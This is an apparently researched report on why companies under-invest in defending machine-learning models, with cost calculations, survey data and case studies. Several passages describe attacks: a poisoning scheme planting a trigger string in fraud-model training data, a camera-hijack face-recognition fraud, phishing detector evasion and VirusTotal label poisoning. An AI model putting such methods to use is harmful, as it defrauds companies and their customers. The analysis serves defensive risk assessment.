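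People also review some of a model's output, so practitioners may think a wrong answer is harmless because somebody will catch it. In the *Mental Models* study, three participants had people check their systems' output for reasons other than defence, and two others recognised that such checks make an attack harder. How much a review helps depends on which outputs the reviewers check. If the payment company's staff check a random 1 per cent of payments, they will see about 2 of the thief's 200.

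Finally, someone else may bear the loss, such as a shop that has already sent the goods or a cardholder who doesn't notice the charge. The people who choose the model may never see these losses in their own accounts.

### Errors that the attacker chooses

The average cost of past errors predicts the cost of future ones well only if the model's errors don't depend on how much is at stake. An attacker deliberately causes errors where more is at stake. The thief's 200 payments raise the share of payments that the company wrongly approves from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Because the thief chose to make payments of 2,000 dollars, these errors cost 400,000 dollars, rather than the 10,000 they would have cost at the usual 50 dollars each. The monthly loss rises from 50,000 to 450,000 dollars, and the average cost of a wrong approval rises from 50 to 375 dollars.

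The error can be written exactly. Let eᵢ be 1 if the model wrongly approves payment i and 0 if it does not, and let cᵢ be the amount of that payment. For N payments, the total loss is

Σ eᵢcᵢ = N × [ē × c̄ + cov(e, c)],

where ē is the error rate, c̄ is the average payment and cov(e, c), the covariance, measures how strongly errors tend to fall on large payments. In an ordinary month the covariance is zero, and multiplying the averages gives the correct 50,000 dollars. In the month of the attack, the averages give only about 60,000 dollars, and the covariance accounts for the other 390,000.

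Criminals can exploit machine-learning systems without knowing about adversarial machine learning. One participant in the *Mental Models* study had seen many intentional circumventions, in which common criminals carried out semi-automated fraud "using gaps in the AI or the processes". The participant thought these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. This is one person's account, and it does not separate weaknesses in the model from weaknesses in the procedures around it. But criminals who repeat whatever paid best last time will also end up exploiting expensive errors.

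For some models, even the worst error an attacker could cause does little harm. If the payment company accepted no payment above 100 dollars, 200 fraudulent payments could cost it at most 20,000 dollars. A model that sorts incoming letters by department might send one to the wrong office, which would delay the letter by a day however clever the attacker is. Practitioners who say that wrong decisions do little harm are therefore right if this is true of the worst error an attacker could cause, but may be wrong if it is true only of the average error.

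### What a hardened model costs

A company that recognises this danger may still decide against hardening its model, meaning altering or retraining it to withstand attacks. Mink and colleagues explain that hardening can make a model worse in other ways. Attackers could often get around earlier defences, so researchers turned to certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, for instance of how much an input must change before the model's answer can change. These defences often make a model less accurate and more complex, and may require a larger one. The company must accept these drawbacks on ordinary inputs too, whether or not anyone attacks.

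Several of Mink and colleagues' interviewees considered the loss of accuracy an obstacle. The analyst who predicted economic trends for a government thought that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money, and that the security staff would have to adapt, "not the modelers". An engineer who worked on logistics, however, thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat could make the whole project collapse. Neither interviewee, as quoted, said how much accuracy would be too much to give up.

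Kakkad and colleagues asked 12 professionals what adopting security practices would affect most. They report that 68 per cent chose accuracy, 16 per cent the time the model takes and 16 per cent its overall performance. These figures presumably mean 8, 2 and 2 people, although 8 out of 12 is 67 per cent. Among non-technical factors, the participants valued ethics most, then convenience, and gave money less priority. This very small group may have seen accuracy as a professional standard more than a source of revenue. Their answers don't show that anyone would reject a defence because of its effect on accuracy.

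Whether that effect is acceptable can be worked out for the payment company. Suppose its hardened model makes 0.1 percentage points more errors, each costing the usual 50 dollars. On 1,000,000 payments that is 1,000 more errors, or 50,000 dollars a month. If the hardened model completely stops the 400,000-dollar attack, it pays for itself only if the monthly chance of that attack is above

50,000 / 400,000 = 12.5 per cent.

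This corresponds to an average of one and a half such attacks a year. If the chance is 5 per cent, hardening saves an average of 20,000 dollars a month and costs 50,000, so the company should keep the model it has. The break-even chance varies a good deal with the assumptions:

| Extra errors (percentage points) | Cost of each | Share of the attack loss prevented | Monthly cost of hardening | Break-even chance per month |
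|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $50 | 100% | $50,000 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | $50 | 50% | $50,000 | 25% |
| 0.02 | $50 | 100% | $10,000 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | $2 | 100% | $2,000 | 0.5% |

The last row applies if the extra errors are honest payments that the model declines. The company then loses only its fee, here 2 dollars, and perhaps some goodwill. A wrong approval and a wrong refusal lower accuracy equally but can differ greatly in cost, so a company should find out which errors a defence adds before rejecting it for lowering accuracy.

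Accuracy is also a poor basis for comparing the defence with the attack. The attack lowers the model's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points and costs 400,000 dollars, while hardening the model lowers it by 0.1 points and costs 50,000 dollars. A data scientist who looked only at accuracy would consider the defence five times as harmful as the attack. Keeping the old model may still be right, because the cost of hardening is certain and the attack is not, but accuracy alone can't justify that decision.

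### When others bear the loss

These calculations treat every loss as the company's own. Suppose instead that shops bear 90 per cent of the loss from stolen cards, because the company takes back the money for any payment a cardholder disputes. The attack then costs the company 40,000 dollars and the shops 360,000.

If hardening only leads to more refusals at 2 dollars each, the company bears the whole cost of 2,000 dollars a month, and its break-even chance of attack rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance of attack, hardening would save an average of 8,000 dollars a month in total, well above its cost. But the company would receive only 800 dollars of that, so it would lose money by protecting the shops. A practitioner there who says that wrong decisions cost little may therefore be right about the company's own losses.

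Shifting losses to others weakens the case for a defence only when they bear a larger share of the attack's cost than of the defence's. If the hardened model's extra errors are wrong approvals, the shops will bear 90 per cent of the cost of those errors as well, and the company's break-even chance stays at 12.5 per cent. Shops might also move to another payment company, though they would first have to learn that a weak model caused their losses.

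Leaks can also harm people outside the company that runs the model. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents feared that clients could use membership inference to learn about their competitors. Those competitors would bear much of the harm, while the company might lose nothing unless the competitors found out.

### How much to spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

The break-even calculation is for a single defence that a company either adopts or doesn't. The Gordon–Loeb model, which the accounting researchers Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, deals with how much to spend on security. In a slightly simplified version, a company would lose L in a breach, which has probability v if the company spends nothing more. Spending z lowers the probability to S(z, v), and each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should choose z to make

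[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

as large as possible. This is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent. The company should stop when another dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by only one dollar.

Suppose 5,000 dollars a month would halve the chance of the 400,000-dollar attack, 10,000 would cut it to a third, 15,000 to a quarter, and so on. The formula is then S = v / (1 + z/5,000), and the best amount depends on the initial chance:

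| Monthly chance without spending | Expected loss without spending | Best monthly spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 20% | $80,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of curves they examined, a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss on protection. Later researchers found other curves for which the best amount can be higher. For one of the two original families, it can be best to spend nothing on an extremely vulnerable system, because protecting it would cost too much. A company could therefore have a sound economic reason not to protect a model it knows is easy to fool.

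But to use the Gordon–Loeb model, the company needs to know the chance of an attack, the loss and the effect of spending. In the table, a company that can't tell whether the chance is 1 or 20 per cent doesn't know whether to spend nothing or 15,000 dollars a month. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers can assess the impact by modelling threats, and that a red team can help assess the likelihood. But a red team mainly shows how easily an attack succeeds, not how often outsiders will try one.

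Data on losses are also scarce. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* points out that research on the impact of attacks covers only specific settings that don't match real applications. Grosse and colleagues recommend estimating the financial loss for each type of attack and application, which would give companies a starting point.

The effect of spending may be the hardest part to estimate, because attackers can adapt to a defence. The Gordon–Loeb model ignores this by treating the threat as fixed. It also counts only the company's own loss. If shops bear most of the cost of an attack, a company that follows the model will spend less than would be best overall.

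### A 77-million-dollar tax fraud

A company will find few real losses to use in such calculations. The most striking comes from ATLAS, a public catalogue in which MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, records attacks on AI systems. MITRE's fact sheet on the catalogue (2023) reports losses of more than 77 million dollars from an attack on a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority.

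AVID, another public database of AI failures, has a more detailed record. Two people in China got past the face recognition that protected a local government's tax system, Shanghai's according to the record. Starting in 2018, they set up a shell company and sent invoices through the tax system to supposed clients. Their method is listed as a "camera hijack", in which the attacker replaces the camera's live picture with prepared images.

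A wrong answer from this system only let someone in, but it became expensive because of what the two people could do afterwards. The average cost of ordinary face-recognition errors, such as a clerk having to try twice after a haircut, would not reflect this.

The amount is doubtful, though. MITRE calls it a loss, while AVID reports that the two people fraudulently collected it. Neither specifies whether the 77 million dollars is the total on the invoices, the money that changed hands or the tax that the government lost, and these could be very different sums. AVID's record is not independent confirmation, because AVID copied the case from ATLAS. ATLAS credits a team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Mink and colleagues list what may be the same case, but as an attack on Ant Group's own face recognition.

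It is also debatable how far this was an attack on the model. AVID classes it as an adversarial example, an input made for evasion. But if the prepared images showed the victims' faces, the system may have recognised them correctly and failed only to detect that nobody was in front of the camera.

Even if the true loss was a tenth of the reported one, the case would show that fooling an AI system can cause very large losses. It can't show what such attacks usually cost, because people submit remarkable cases to catalogues, and MITRE presents this one as a reason to care about AI security.

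### What the breach surveys measure

Surveys of data breaches cover far more organisations, but most of their figures don't measure the cost of attacks on models. The best-known series is IBM's annual study. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the 2026 edition, and IBM paid for it and analysed the results, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The two have worked together on the series for 21 years, according to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), so they also produced the 2025 edition together.

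| Edition | Figure | What it covers | Attack on a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.44 million | Average cost of all breaches | No |
| 2025 | 13% | Organisations reporting a breach of AI models or applications | Only some |
| 2026 | $4.99 million | Average cost of all breaches | No |
| 2026 | More than 20% | Organisations reporting a breach targeting AI models or applications | Only some |
| 2026 | $6 million | Average cost of breaches in which attackers used AI | No |
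| 2026 | $6 million | Average cost of a breach by model inversion | Yes |

The 13 per cent in the 2025 edition would be about 78 of the 600 organisations. Nearly all of them lacked proper access controls, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*, so many intruders may not have needed to fool a model. Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reports that another 8 per cent did not know whether they had suffered such a breach. The increase to more than 20 per cent in 2026 could reflect more attacks, but companies also had more AI systems to attack by then.

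Only the last row gives a cost for an attack on a model itself. The figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) and concerns model inversion, in which attackers reconstruct training data. Oddly, IBM gives the same figure, 6 million dollars, for breaches in which attackers used AI. The two averages may happen to round to the same number, or IBM may have mislabelled one of them.

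The average is probably based on few cases, since only about a fifth of the organisations reported any breach of AI models or applications, and many of those breaches began outside the model. In a small group, one large loss can greatly raise the average. If nine companies lost 2 million dollars each and a tenth company lost 42 million, the average would be 6 million, three times what a typical company lost.

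The study also leaves out undetected attacks. IBM attributes the rise in the overall average to the costs of detection, escalation and lost business, much of which a company incurs only after it discovers a breach. A company that never notices that someone has reconstructed its training data won't pay these costs or report the attack. The study covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach, so a company that has not been breached can't use the 6 million dollars as its expected loss.

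None of these figures gives a cost for evasion, the attack in the payment example. *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, an account of the 2025 edition by ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes evasion attacks as rare but potentially very damaging. IBM's report based its view of the damage on earlier research that had shown what such attacks could do. Four out of five organisations claimed to be assessing their risk of evasion, which is surprising because almost none of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had tested a model against an attacker. Organisations that have recently suffered a breach may be more careful than others, but a risk assessment can also be a discussion in a meeting, without anyone trying to fool the model or working out what a successful attack would cost.

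## How do company structure and budgets push the threat down the list?

A data scientist at the payment company may believe that thieves can fool the fraud model, and that this would be expensive, but still do nothing. To build a defence, they need a reason to learn about attacks, information from other teams, time, and money for tools or specialists. In their 2023 interviews, Mink and colleagues found obstacles to each of these, but the interviews don't show which obstacle is the most common.

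### Nobody asks for a defence

Machine learning changes too quickly for anyone to follow all of it, so the interviewees mostly learned what their projects, employers or degrees required. Clients and managers often set a project's requirements, and several interviewees doubted that these people knew or cared about attacks on models. Only one interviewee, the data scientist at a defence contractor, recalled an assigned task that took attacks into account.

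Compliance rules made people learn about security, but not about attacks on models. One interviewee described the company's training as "very, very general things", such as not writing passwords on sticky notes. Another had taken privacy certificates "to convince the big clients", so clients can evidently influence what practitioners learn. But Mink and colleagues knew of no commercial certificate in defending models, so clients could not have demanded one.

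Interviewees rarely learned much about machine-learning security from courses or colleagues. Two of the three who had studied the subject at university said that the course consisted mostly of reading research papers. The defence contractor's data scientist guessed that one practitioner in ten could understand such papers. Another interviewee's company held lunches where staff presented their work to other teams, but the interviewee said that no one had ever given a talk on security.

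Insurers may have begun to ask for more security testing of AI systems. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 300 large US companies, in which 44 per cent of the executives said their insurer required proof of penetration testing of their AI systems, where hired testers try to break in. Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits if companies believe that insurers demand it. An insurer might also accept a test of the logins around an AI system, even if nobody tried to fool the model.

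### Teams that do not talk to each other

One engineer told Mink and colleagues, "We also don't know what other teams are doing." A data engineer knew little about the models that colleagues would build with the data. The banking manager who expected the security team to be the first line of defence against attacks on the bank's models said of that team, "We have never worked on a project together." The manager was therefore relying on people who may not have known who could query the models or what the models did.

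This separation makes poisoning especially easy to miss, because the attack enters with one team's data and takes effect in another's product. Suppose the payment company has a data team that collects and labels past payments, a modelling team that trains the fraud model and a product team that runs it. A thief makes 300 payments with their own cards. The payments are large, late at night and suspicious in other ways, and all have the same odd string in the reference field. Nobody disputes them, so the data team correctly labels them honest. The model may then learn to approve any payment with that string, including later ones on stolen cards.

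Each team can run its usual checks and find nothing. The data team looks for missing values and wrong formats, and the thief's records have neither. The modelling team tests the model on held-back examples. If it picks these at random from the same records, they will include some of the thief's honest payments, and the test will count the model's approval of them as correct. The security team finds no intruder, because the thief only made payments.

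The product team eventually sees the fraud losses, but the cause is in records that another team collected months earlier. The product team will probably ask for a new model, which the modelling team may train on data that still contain the 300 payments. In an evasion attack, the altered input and the wrong answer at least both occur in the product team's own system.

The teams' budgets make the problem worse. Suppose this attack would cost 400,000 dollars and has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any month. The data team could halve that chance by spending 5,000 dollars a month on tracing unusual records. The company would save an average of 10,000 dollars a month, twice what it spent. But the data team would pay for the tracing and the saving would appear in the product team's accounts, so a data team with its own budget and deadlines has little reason to do the work.

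### Everyone names somebody else

One data scientist in the study by Mink and colleagues said there was "no person as such, responsible for the security". Others assigned security to a different role. An engineer who worked on logistics said it was the security programmer's job, and an analyst named the security or IT staff. A data scientist thought a resulting bug would be a matter for web developers, while a software engineer held the company's owner responsible for a breach. Several of these participants wanted to pass the task on whether or not the people in the other role knew anything about attacks on models.

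Some interviewees did act without instructions. The same software engineer had removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right. One person can delete a column of names in an afternoon, but protecting a model against evasion takes longer and may require changes to other people's systems.

The logistics engineer said projects had very short schedules and "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". The software engineer pointed out that learning about defences also takes time.

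A company could hire specialists instead. The defence contractor's data scientist thought this would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and cost millions of dollars a year. At a 5 per cent monthly chance of losing 400,000 dollars, the payment company's expected loss is 240,000 dollars a year, so hiring such a team would make no sense. A bank with 20 models, each at similar risk, has an expected loss of 4.8 million dollars a year and might justify the expense.

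Ready-made tools would be cheaper, and several already existed in 2023, but none of the interviewees knew of any. Earlier research cited by Mink and colleagues found that people adopt security tools mainly when someone they trust recommends them, and no colleague had told any interviewee about a tool for protecting models. The separation between teams may therefore partly explain why the interviewees didn't know of the tools. The alternative was to build a defence from a research paper, and one engineer said that reproducing a paper's results was "never straightforward".

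Defences can be rare even if few companies are badly organised. Suppose a defence needs a requirement, communication between teams, a responsible person, time, money and a suitable tool. If 80 per cent of companies have each of these, independently of the others, only about 26 per cent will have all six. In practice they are linked. For example, a client who insists on a defence may also pay for it and make the company put someone in charge.

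### The defence contractor

The data scientist at the defence contractor was the exception, mainly because their team regularly saw attacks. This participant was also the only one of the 21 with colleagues who called themselves experts in both cybersecurity and machine learning.

Military clients often set no requirements for defending models either, so they do not explain the difference. The team set its own because it had seen what could happen. This suggests that frequent, visible attacks can overcome some organisational obstacles, although it is only one case. The case also fits a simpler explanation, that people build defences where the threat is greatest. Even this participant thought that many companies would love to have security but couldn't afford the experts.

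### Ownership and money in 2026

The people Mink and colleagues interviewed mostly built models or prepared data for them, and as freelancers they may have been more isolated than permanent staff. Respondents to newer surveys were chief information security officers (CISOs), the managers responsible for an organisation's security. Their answers show whether the problems reach management, but the questions are usually about "AI risk" or "AI security" in general.

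Responsibility for the security of AI systems was still unclear in many companies. In Pentera's survey, 56 per cent of executives said that several teams shared it, 20 per cent said that the security team alone was responsible, and 16 per cent said that the IT or infrastructure team was. Pentera considers sharing a risk because it can leave gaps between the teams' work. This is plausible, but the survey did not test whether companies with shared responsibility suffered more attacks, and sharing can also mean that teams cooperate.

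IANS (2026) surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026 with Artico Search, a recruitment firm. It compared those who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next 24 months with those who were pessimistic:

| What the CISOs reported | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| The company has clearly defined who owns AI governance | 74% | 40% |
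| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |

The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, unless one of the groups was very small. The two groups differed by only 12 points in the maturity of their AI security programmes, so optimism was more closely associated with organisation than with technical progress.

But these correlations are with CISOs' confidence and don't measure how safe their companies are. A well-run company may have both clear ownership and a confident CISO, and a CISO who controls the budget may be reluctant to sound pessimistic about the future. The respondents and a firm that recruits CISOs also stand to gain from the conclusion that CISOs need more authority. The results fit what the model builders said in 2023, but they don't show that assigning an owner leads to better defences.

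Written rules were more common than technical measures in the same survey. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), 66 per cent of organisations had a separate AI policy, but only 19 per cent had defences against prompt injection and 16 per cent used adversarial testing designed for AI. One manager can write a policy, whereas a useful test needs people who understand the model, time from the team that built it and someone to fix the flaws it finds.

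ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* reports from IBM's 2026 breach study that the share using adversarial testing rose from 22 to 25 per cent in a year, while staff training on AI risks fell from 36 to 30 per cent. The drop in training won't help with the lack of knowledge that the 2023 interviewees described.

#### More duties than money

Security managers say their duties are growing faster than their resources. Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* reports that 79 per cent of CISOs in a 2026 survey by Proofpoint, a security software company, said their organisation expected them to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. In the *2026 Cybersecurity Study* by ISG, a consultancy, 58 per cent of respondents considered their security budget insufficient for AI-related risks. These figures may overstate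 the shortage, because managers in most departments would probably like more money and both firms sell services to those who receive it.

By contrast, only 17 per cent of the executives surveyed by Pentera named a limited budget as one of their two biggest barriers to securing AI systems. Half named a lack of expertise, and 48 per cent could not see well enough where their company used AI. But expertise costs money, as the defence contractor's data scientist pointed out, so some executives who named that barrier may not have had the budget to hire experts.

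Security budgets grew by only 5 per cent on average in 2026, according to another IANS and Artico Search survey, this one of more than 500 security executives (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*). Forty-five per cent of organisations kept their budgets flat and 10 per cent cut them. Median growth was zero, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, so a minority of companies with large increases raised the average.

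In the same survey, 69 per cent of the CISOs chose "AI for security" as their main priority for new money, meaning AI that helps security teams do their work, such as software that sorts alerts. A company can spend a great deal on this without protecting any of its own models. AI security tooling made up 3 per cent of the average security budget. In a budget of 1 million dollars, that is 30,000 dollars, much less than one specialist's salary.

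Where AI sits in a company's budget also seems to matter. Lagonsin reports that about 70 per cent of organisations that track AI as its own budget item increased its funding, compared with 42 per cent of those that include it in the general security budget and 31 per cent of those that fund it from IT, data or innovation budgets. A separate item may protect the money from competing demands, but a company that already intends to spend more on AI is more likely to create one. In Pentera's survey, only 1 per cent of companies had a separate budget for securing their AI systems.

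News of an attack on another company probably wouldn't increase a security budget much. Of the executives whose security budgets grew, only 3 per cent gave a major breach in their industry as the main reason, while 48 per cent cited increased business or operational risk. A data scientist seeking money to defend a fraud model may therefore do better to show what a successful attack would cost the company than to describe an attack on a competitor.

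One survey suggests faster change. ETR (2026), a technology research firm, surveyed 517 security leaders and found that 59 per cent planned to spend more on protecting language models and other generative AI. This was the leading area for planned growth, ahead of cloud security for the first time. However, these leaders may not spend as planned, and a small budget can grow quickly and still be small.

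### Have managers simply ranked the threat correctly?

Managers might also give attacks on models low priority because phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched software are more dangerous. In that case, the low priority would be sensible, and it would explain why no one has the job or the budget to defend against these attacks.

Managers' own reports support this explanation. Among companies that told Pentera they had suffered a successful cyberattack in the previous 24 months, 63 per cent said it affected systems exposed to the web, 60 per cent said employees' devices, 53 per cent said identity and access controls, and 18 per cent said AI systems. In the Proofpoint survey, CISOs were most concerned about the takeover of cloud accounts. ETR found that identity security, which controls who can log in to what, was still the highest priority overall, despite planned growth in AI spending.

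Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a survey by RH-ISAC, where retail and hospitality companies share threat information. CISOs named AI as their most frequent source of friction, but the top items in their plans were finding and fixing software weaknesses and checking every access request, even from inside the company. Their main worry about AI was that employees would leak data through public tools, which is not an attack on a model.

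None of these surveys measures how often attackers try to fool models. Pentera's 18 per cent includes AI systems that intruders reached with a stolen password, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Also, 82 per cent of the companies used AI only in some teams or in trials, so attackers had fewer AI systems to aim at than laptops or websites. The figures are good evidence that most companies should deal with ordinary break-ins first, but they don't reliably show how much lower attacks on models should rank.

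The explanation also assumes that someone has compared the risks. Most of the model builders whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had either not heard of evasion or assumed that it was somebody else's concern, so they had not weighed it against phishing. A security manager who has never worked with model builders may not know which models outsiders can query, and so may be unable to rank the risk of attacks on them. The company may still have put the risks in the right order, but that would be partly luck.

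The figures on testing suggest that some organisations choose to put it off and others lack the means to do it. In the IANS survey, 71 per cent of organisations had not done adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37 per cent said it was not currently a priority. If both percentages refer to all respondents, about half of the organisations without testing had chosen to put it off. The rest, 34 per cent of all respondents, had not tested either, but did not call testing a low priority. Lack of staff, time or a responsible person could explain that group better than a deliberate choice.

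A company can rank threats correctly and still have no money for a worthwhile defence. Suppose the payment company has 10,000 dollars a month to spend. Stronger logins would cost the whole amount and reduce the monthly chance of a million-dollar break-in from 4 to 1 per cent, saving an average of 30,000 dollars. A defence for its fraud model would cost 5,000 dollars and halve the 5 per cent chance of the 400,000-dollar attack, saving an average of 10,000. The logins save 3 dollars for each dollar spent and the defence saves 2, so the company is right to buy the logins first, but that leaves nothing for the defence.

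## Do practitioners underrate the threat, or do researchers overrate it?

Managers who deal with ordinary break-ins first may have ranked the threats correctly, even if few of them have compared the risks. In practice, attackers seldom seem to use the methods common in research papers, which supports the managers' ranking. But they do attack models, often with very simple tricks, and they have new opportunities now that some language models read text written by outsiders.

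### What attackers did to a phishing detector

Much research on evasion relies on gradients. A gradient shows how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so an attacker who can compute it knows which pixels to alter. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals work this way. The team included university researchers and people from Meta and Norton.

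They searched the AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures, and found none caused by such inputs. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose detector uses neural networks to recognise phishing websites, which imitate a known brand to steal passwords or card numbers. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples, so experts had to check them by hand.

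The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found simple, decades-old tricks, but no sign that anyone had computed a gradient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, an analysis of 451,000 real phishing sites, describes similarly simple tricks. Some phishers removed the brand's logo, and others imitated a harmless one.

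*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) calls these 9,000 samples "evasions", but a page can confuse a detector even if its maker never thought about the detector. The figure therefore isn't a count of deliberate attacks on the model.

The sample may also be missing the best attacks. Draganovic and colleagues describe what seems to be the same detector. It compares each page with the websites of known brands and gives it a confidence score for imitating one of them. It treats high-scoring pages as phishing, lets low-scoring pages through as harmless, and sends only those in between to a person. A phisher who used gradients well would aim for a low score, and a page that got one would never reach the people whose decisions produced the data. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can prove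 it yet.

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed some of their 126 participants phishing pages that had got past the detector's stricter threshold, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most people, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. A practitioner can therefore reasonably give low priority to some of the detector's mistakes, but needs to know which ones also fool people.

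### A whole system is harder to attack than a model

Researchers often test an attack on a single model that answers every query immediately. Facebook's spam filter, another of the cases that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, by contrast has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The top layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The result doesn't appear immediately, so a spammer may not know which action caused a block or whether a model was involved.

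A spammer has to get past every layer. If each of the four layers independently stopped 80 per cent of attempts, only 0.16 per cent would get through. More would get through if the same trick worked on several layers, but an experiment on the last model alone would still greatly overstate the spammer's chances.

Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which can also be misleading. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, rather than an algorithm, to decide what to change on the pages. For a criminal with plenty of queries but little time, the third-placed team's method might well be better.

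Researchers rarely report costs of this kind. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 of which considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own work. A company could read all 88 without learning which attacks a criminal could afford, though Apruzzese and colleagues do not claim that the individual papers are wrong.

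### Assumptions about the attacker

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this complaint before the phishing study did. It argued that papers on defences against altered inputs had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. In the usual game, the attacker receives an image that the model classifies correctly and may change it only slightly, often too little for a person to notice.

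Few real attackers have to obey that rule. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to avoid a copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and don't mind an odd border or a picture filmed from a television screen. People do use such methods. A filter that could withstand every invisible change might still fail to recognise a cropped version of the match.

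Cases where the attacker would need to be subtle are surprisingly hard to find. One candidate is an advertisement with a hidden command that makes a voice assistant buy something. But the attacker would need to hide the command only if a person was listening, and that person would also hear the assistant confirm the purchase, so the example works only if the assistant stays silent. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism.

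Researchers can also assume too much access. A year after their survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data what outsiders could see or change. They compared the answers with published attacks. The table shows how many queries practitioners allowed and how many the attacks needed:

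| Number of queries | Practitioners who allow it | Evasion papers (black-box) | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most of the evasion attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 per cent of practitioners reported a limit in that range, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a model that allows more. At least 24.1 per cent of respondents, or about 30 per cent of those who answered the question, therefore had a model that permitted enough queries. These shares are approximate, partly because the paper elsewhere gives the share whose models outsiders could not query as 48.1 per cent, not 36.5.

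The researchers' assumptions about poisoning were further from practice. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three more. Only 6.6 per cent of practitioners said that outsiders could access their training data directly, and 30.3 per cent used no data from public sources. Still, an attacker may need much less poisoned data than these papers assumed, as the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed for language models. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1 per cent) took a model from somebody else and trained it further, and that model could already contain a backdoor.

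Full knowledge of the model was rare too. Only 4.1 per cent of practitioners gave outsiders enough access for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6 per cent for black-box evasion. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they usually do, but that all six of the attacks they studied are possible in practice. The answers came from practitioners, who may not know every way into their systems, and don't show how often attacks happen. The questionnaire asked how likely respondents were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were not useful to the researchers.

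### Recorded attacks

The argument that practitioners underrate the threat begins with attacks that have happened. Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post abusive messages. This was an attack, since people set out to make the system misbehave, and it harmed Microsoft's reputation and those who read the messages. Whether it was poisoning is less clear, because some of the worst messages came from users who told Tay to repeat what they wrote, which requires no change to the model.

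The attackers in the VirusTotal case were probably more skilled. VirusTotal checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs, and security companies use its data to train detectors. In 2020, somebody uploaded many altered copies of one piece of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Antivirus programs still assigned the copies to the same ransomware family, although some of the copies would not run. Training a detector on these labels could have made it less accurate. Nobody has established who uploaded the copies or why, and there is no known loss.

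Both cases are in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which separates incidents from exercises, meaning tests by researchers or security teams. Other lists separate them less carefully. *The History of Adversarial AI*, a 2021 conference talk by Polyakov and Neelou, listed the poisoning of VirusTotal, the cloning of the language model GPT-2 and the evasion of Cylance's malware detector as "real incidents". Researchers carried out the GPT-2 and Cylance attacks, which showed that such attacks were possible, but not that any criminal wanted to make them.

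The ATLAS incidents are therefore fewer and less damaging than a reader would expect from the length of the catalogue. The largest reported loss is $77 million from the tax fraud, but both the amount and the model's role are doubtful. If such catalogues were the only evidence, practitioners could reasonably say that attacks on models are rare and minor.

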